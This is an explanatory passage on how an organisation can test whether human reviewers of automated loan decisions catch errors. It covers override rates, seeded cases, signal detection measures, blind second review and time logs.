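Alves and colleagues warn about training the software to specialise in the cases it will keep, as some other methods do. If half the reviewers are ill, the software has to decide the cases it handles worst.

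Since the outcomes of past refusals are unknown, a lender could use learning to defer mainly to catch errors of fact. It would also need to look for private information missing from its past data, for example by giving applicants a box to explain unusual circumstances. Recchia and colleagues' work supports looking for such information. They reanalysed an earlier, more hopeful experiment on people working with a language model, and found that its good results were probably due partly to people having information the model lacked.

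### Does the design of the work matter?

Reviewers also have to stay interested in looking for errors. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on 82 exam answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. They often tried to check every answer, but found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the kinds of mistake the AI tended to make, or to concentrate on borderline marks.

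In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed an AI assistant's conversations with students. The tutors disliked the repetition, felt cut off from the students and each other, and could not see whether their comments changed anything. The researchers then changed the interface. A filter that let tutors choose which conversations to read made the work more stimulating, and a way to share cases with colleagues created a sense of community. The tutors still doubted that their work mattered. The researchers think interface design cannot fix this unless the tutors' comments visibly affect the system.

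Both studies examined how people experienced the work, not how many errors they caught, and eight tutors is a very small group. But their suggestions would take little time to try. A monthly one-hour meeting about errors found and missed would take ten reviewer hours at the bank, enough for 20 full checks, and would give loan reviewers some of the feedback they lack.

### Why the override rate is a poor measure

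A manager may start by counting overrides to find out whether review catches errors. Suppose two offices each review 1,000 automated decisions, 50 of which are wrong, and each overrides 60.

| | Office A | Office B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overrides | 60 | 60 |
| Errors corrected | 40 | 3 |
| Right decisions spoiled | 20 | 57 |
| Wrong decisions left | 30 | 104 |

Suppose two offices each review 1,000 automated decisions, 50 of which are wrong, and each overrides 60, a rate of 6%. Office A corrects 40 wrong decisions and overturns 20 right ones, which leaves 30 wrong. Office B corrects three and overturns 57 right ones, which leaves 104 wrong. Someone who picked 60 files at random to override would do as well as Office B on average, because 5% of the decisions are wrong.

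Setting a target for overrides would make matters worse. If Office A's manager thought 6% was too high and ordered fewer overrides, reviewers might stop correcting real errors. If he ordered more, reviewers could reach any target by changing decisions at random.

Checklists have a similar weakness. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, give examples of checklist items, such as whether someone has told the reviewer about the tendency to trust AI too much and whether the system has a stop button. These are quick to verify, but a reviewer who has been told about automation bias can still confirm every wrong refusal. As an alternative, they describe testing whether reviewers detect wrong outputs and override them correctly.

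### Seeded cases

An organisation can run such a test with a *seeded case*, which is a case with a known error placed in the normal queue. The bank could take an old application whose facts it has verified, delete the applicant's credit limit, recalculate the score and send the refusal to a reviewer. It would then record whether the reviewer notices the error. The system must intercept the reviewer's decision so that the applicant doesn't receive a letter.

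The bank also needs cases it knows were decided correctly, because a reviewer who objected to everything would catch every seeded error. Suppose it uses 100 seeded errors and 400 verified correct refusals. The reviewers catch 30 of the errors and wrongly object to 20 of the correct refusals, so their catch rate is 30% and their false-alarm rate is 5%. At 7.2 minutes per file, the test takes 60 hours of review time, or 5% of the team's month, plus the time to prepare the files.

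With only 100 seeded errors, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate runs from roughly 22% to 40%. For a single reviewer who catches three out of ten, it runs from about 11% to 60%, which is far too wide for ranking staff. To have a good chance of detecting an improvement from 30% to 45%, the bank would need about 160 seeded errors under the old arrangement and another 160 under the new one. A small lender might have to collect results for a year or share a test with other lenders.

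### Telling skill apart from willingness to object

Reviewers may catch more errors because they have become better at recognising them, or because they now object to more decisions overall, including correct ones. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose using *signal detection theory* to tell these apart. It separates *sensitivity*, which is how well someone can distinguish wrong results from right ones, from *response bias*, which is how readily they report an error given the same evidence.

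The usual measure of sensitivity is *d′*, pronounced "d-prime". As *Signal Detection*, a teaching guide, explains, the theory treats the evidence as coming from two overlapping distributions, here one for right decisions and one for wrong ones. d′ measures how far apart they are for a particular observer. The standard version assumes two bell curves of equal width, which gives

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

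where z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For the bank's reviewers, z(30%) is −0.52 and z(5%) is −1.64, so d′ is about 1.12. Someone who guessed would have a d′ of zero, and someone with a 93% catch rate and 7% false alarms would have a d′ of about 3. The uncertainty in the bank's catch rate alone means that the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.9 to 1.4.

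| Reviewers | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The bank's team today | 30% | 5% | 1.12 |
| The same team, told to object more | 50% | 13% | 1.13 |
| A team with better evidence | 50% | 5% | 1.64 |

The second team catches more errors than the first without being any better at recognising them. The third team has really improved.

Even the third team isn't yet good enough to override decisions on its own. If 50 of 1,000 decisions are wrong, today's team would catch 15 of the errors but object to about 48 of the 950 right decisions. If every objection became an override, about 83 decisions would be wrong, compared with 50 without review. The total would be about 149 if the team were told to object more, and about 73 with the third team. At today's catch rate of 30%, review would reduce errors only if the false-alarm rate were below 1.6%.

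The bank could solve much of this problem by treating an objection as a request for a second check. Today's team would send a colleague 63 files per 1,000, which would take about 31 hours at 30 minutes each. The colleague would need to tell the 15 real errors from the 48 false alarms, for instance by getting a card statement.

This calculation also helps explain why a reviewer might rarely object. If most decisions are right and each mistake counts the same, a reviewer with a d′ of 1.12 who wanted as few wrong decisions as possible would override fewer than two in 1,000. Urging him to override more often would increase the number of wrong decisions. To reduce it, he needs evidence that separates right decisions from wrong ones more clearly.

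### Second reviews and time logs

Seeded cases show how reviewers handle errors the bank has invented. To see how they handle real errors, the bank can use *blind second review*, in which another employee examines a random sample of finished files without seeing the score or the first decision. Knowing that a colleague had already confirmed a refusal could anchor the second reviewer's judgment, just as the score could.

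Suppose second reviewers spend 30 minutes on each of 200 confirmed refusals and find that nine were wrong. That is 4.5%, with a 95% interval from about 2.4% to 8.3%, so 10,000 confirmed refusals would contain about 240 to 830 such errors. The real number is probably higher, because second reviewers also miss errors. If they catch 60% of them, the sample contained about 15. The bank should also sample the overrides to estimate how often reviewers replaced a correct decision with a wrong one. At 30 minutes each, checking 200 confirmations and 50 overrides would take 125 hours.

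Time logs take little extra work to collect, because the software can record how long each file was open and which documents the reviewer looked at. They can't prove that he checked anything, since a file may stay open while he does something else. But if he confirms a refusal in four seconds without opening the credit bureau's file, he can't have checked it for a missing credit limit. The logs can also show whether reviewers open fewer documents as the queue grows. Managers should not turn them into speed targets, because that would penalise careful reading.

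### What if reviewers recognise the test?

Reviewers may learn to spot seeded cases. If every seeded case has a blank credit limit or an applicant with an odd name, staff will soon look for those signs, and the catch rate will rise without any benefit to real applicants. The bank can reduce this risk by copying the variety of errors found in blind second reviews and by having someone outside the team choose the cases. If reviewers catch 70% of seeded errors while second reviews keep finding as many wrong refusals as before, they have probably learned to recognise the seeded cases.

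Staff who know that some cases are tests may pay more attention to every case, though this benefit may not last. But seeding can distort the result if real errors are very rare. Adding 100 seeded errors to 10,000 files that contain 500 real ones hardly changes how often reviewers see an error. If the files contain only ten real ones, reviewers will see errors about 11 times as often as they normally would, and because of the prevalence effect, the test will overstate the share of errors they normally catch.

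Some errors cannot be planted convincingly in test cases. A reviewer who phones an invented applicant about a hospital stay will reach nobody or discover the test. Such tests therefore mainly measure how well reviewers find mistakes in the case file, and may understate the ability of those who are good at talking to applicants.

### What if people disagree about what an error is?

A missing credit limit is clearly an error. It is less clear whether a bank is wrong to refuse a home loan to parents on parental leave, or whether a manager has rejected the better of two candidates. Langer, Baum and Schlicker argue that their approach can cover unfair decisions as well as inaccurate ones, but only after somebody chooses a standard of fairness. Langer and colleagues add in their 2025 paper that fairness has several definitions and no system can satisfy all of them at once.

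An organisation can still test reviewers against particular standards, such as equal treatment. It could send them pairs of files that differ only in the applicant's nationality and check whether their decisions differ. This would not reveal a rule that is applied identically to everyone but excludes far more people from one group. Gaube and colleagues assign the search for such patterns to a separate layer of "systemic" oversight, in which people look at days or weeks of data and can have the system redesigned or retrained.

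For decisions that depend on judgement, the bank could give the same file to several reviewers without telling them the score. If they often disagree, an applicant's result depends on who reviews her file, and the bank may need clearer rules. But agreement doesn't prove that the reviewers are right. The Dutch officials who stopped a whole childcare benefit over a small missing payment might have agreed with each other every time.

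Langer, Lazar and Baum warn that without concrete standards, an organisation can justify almost any arrangement afterwards as the best possible. Before testing, the bank should therefore write down what counts as an error and what result would be a failure.

### In what order should an organisation run the checks?

The bank should check time logs first, because they are easy to collect and may reveal a problem that makes further testing pointless. If reviewers spend a few seconds on each file or can't open the bureau's data, they can't find the missing limit. The bank should give them time and access before it tests their skill.

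Blind second review comes next, since it shows which errors are common and supplies realistic material for seeded cases. The bank can then run the seeded test to measure the catch rate and false-alarm rate. With the numbers above, the two steps would take 185 hours, about 15% of one month's review time.

It is worth changing how people work only after that, one change at a time. The bank could hide the score at first in a random half of the files and show it immediately in the other half, with about 160 seeded errors in each. Splitting the files is better than splitting the reviewers, because with only ten people, one unusually good reviewer could decide the result. The bank should compare errors corrected, correct decisions changed to wrong ones, and minutes spent, because a slow method may catch more errors per file but fewer per month.

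Langer, Lazar and Baum leave open how often to repeat such tests, but mention software updates and staff changes as possible occasions. A new threshold is also a good reason to repeat them, because it changes both the workload and the kinds of case that reviewers see. If reviewers still make more correct decisions wrong than wrong decisions right, the bank should stop letting them override decisions alone, and use their time for appeals and for files that a document can settle.
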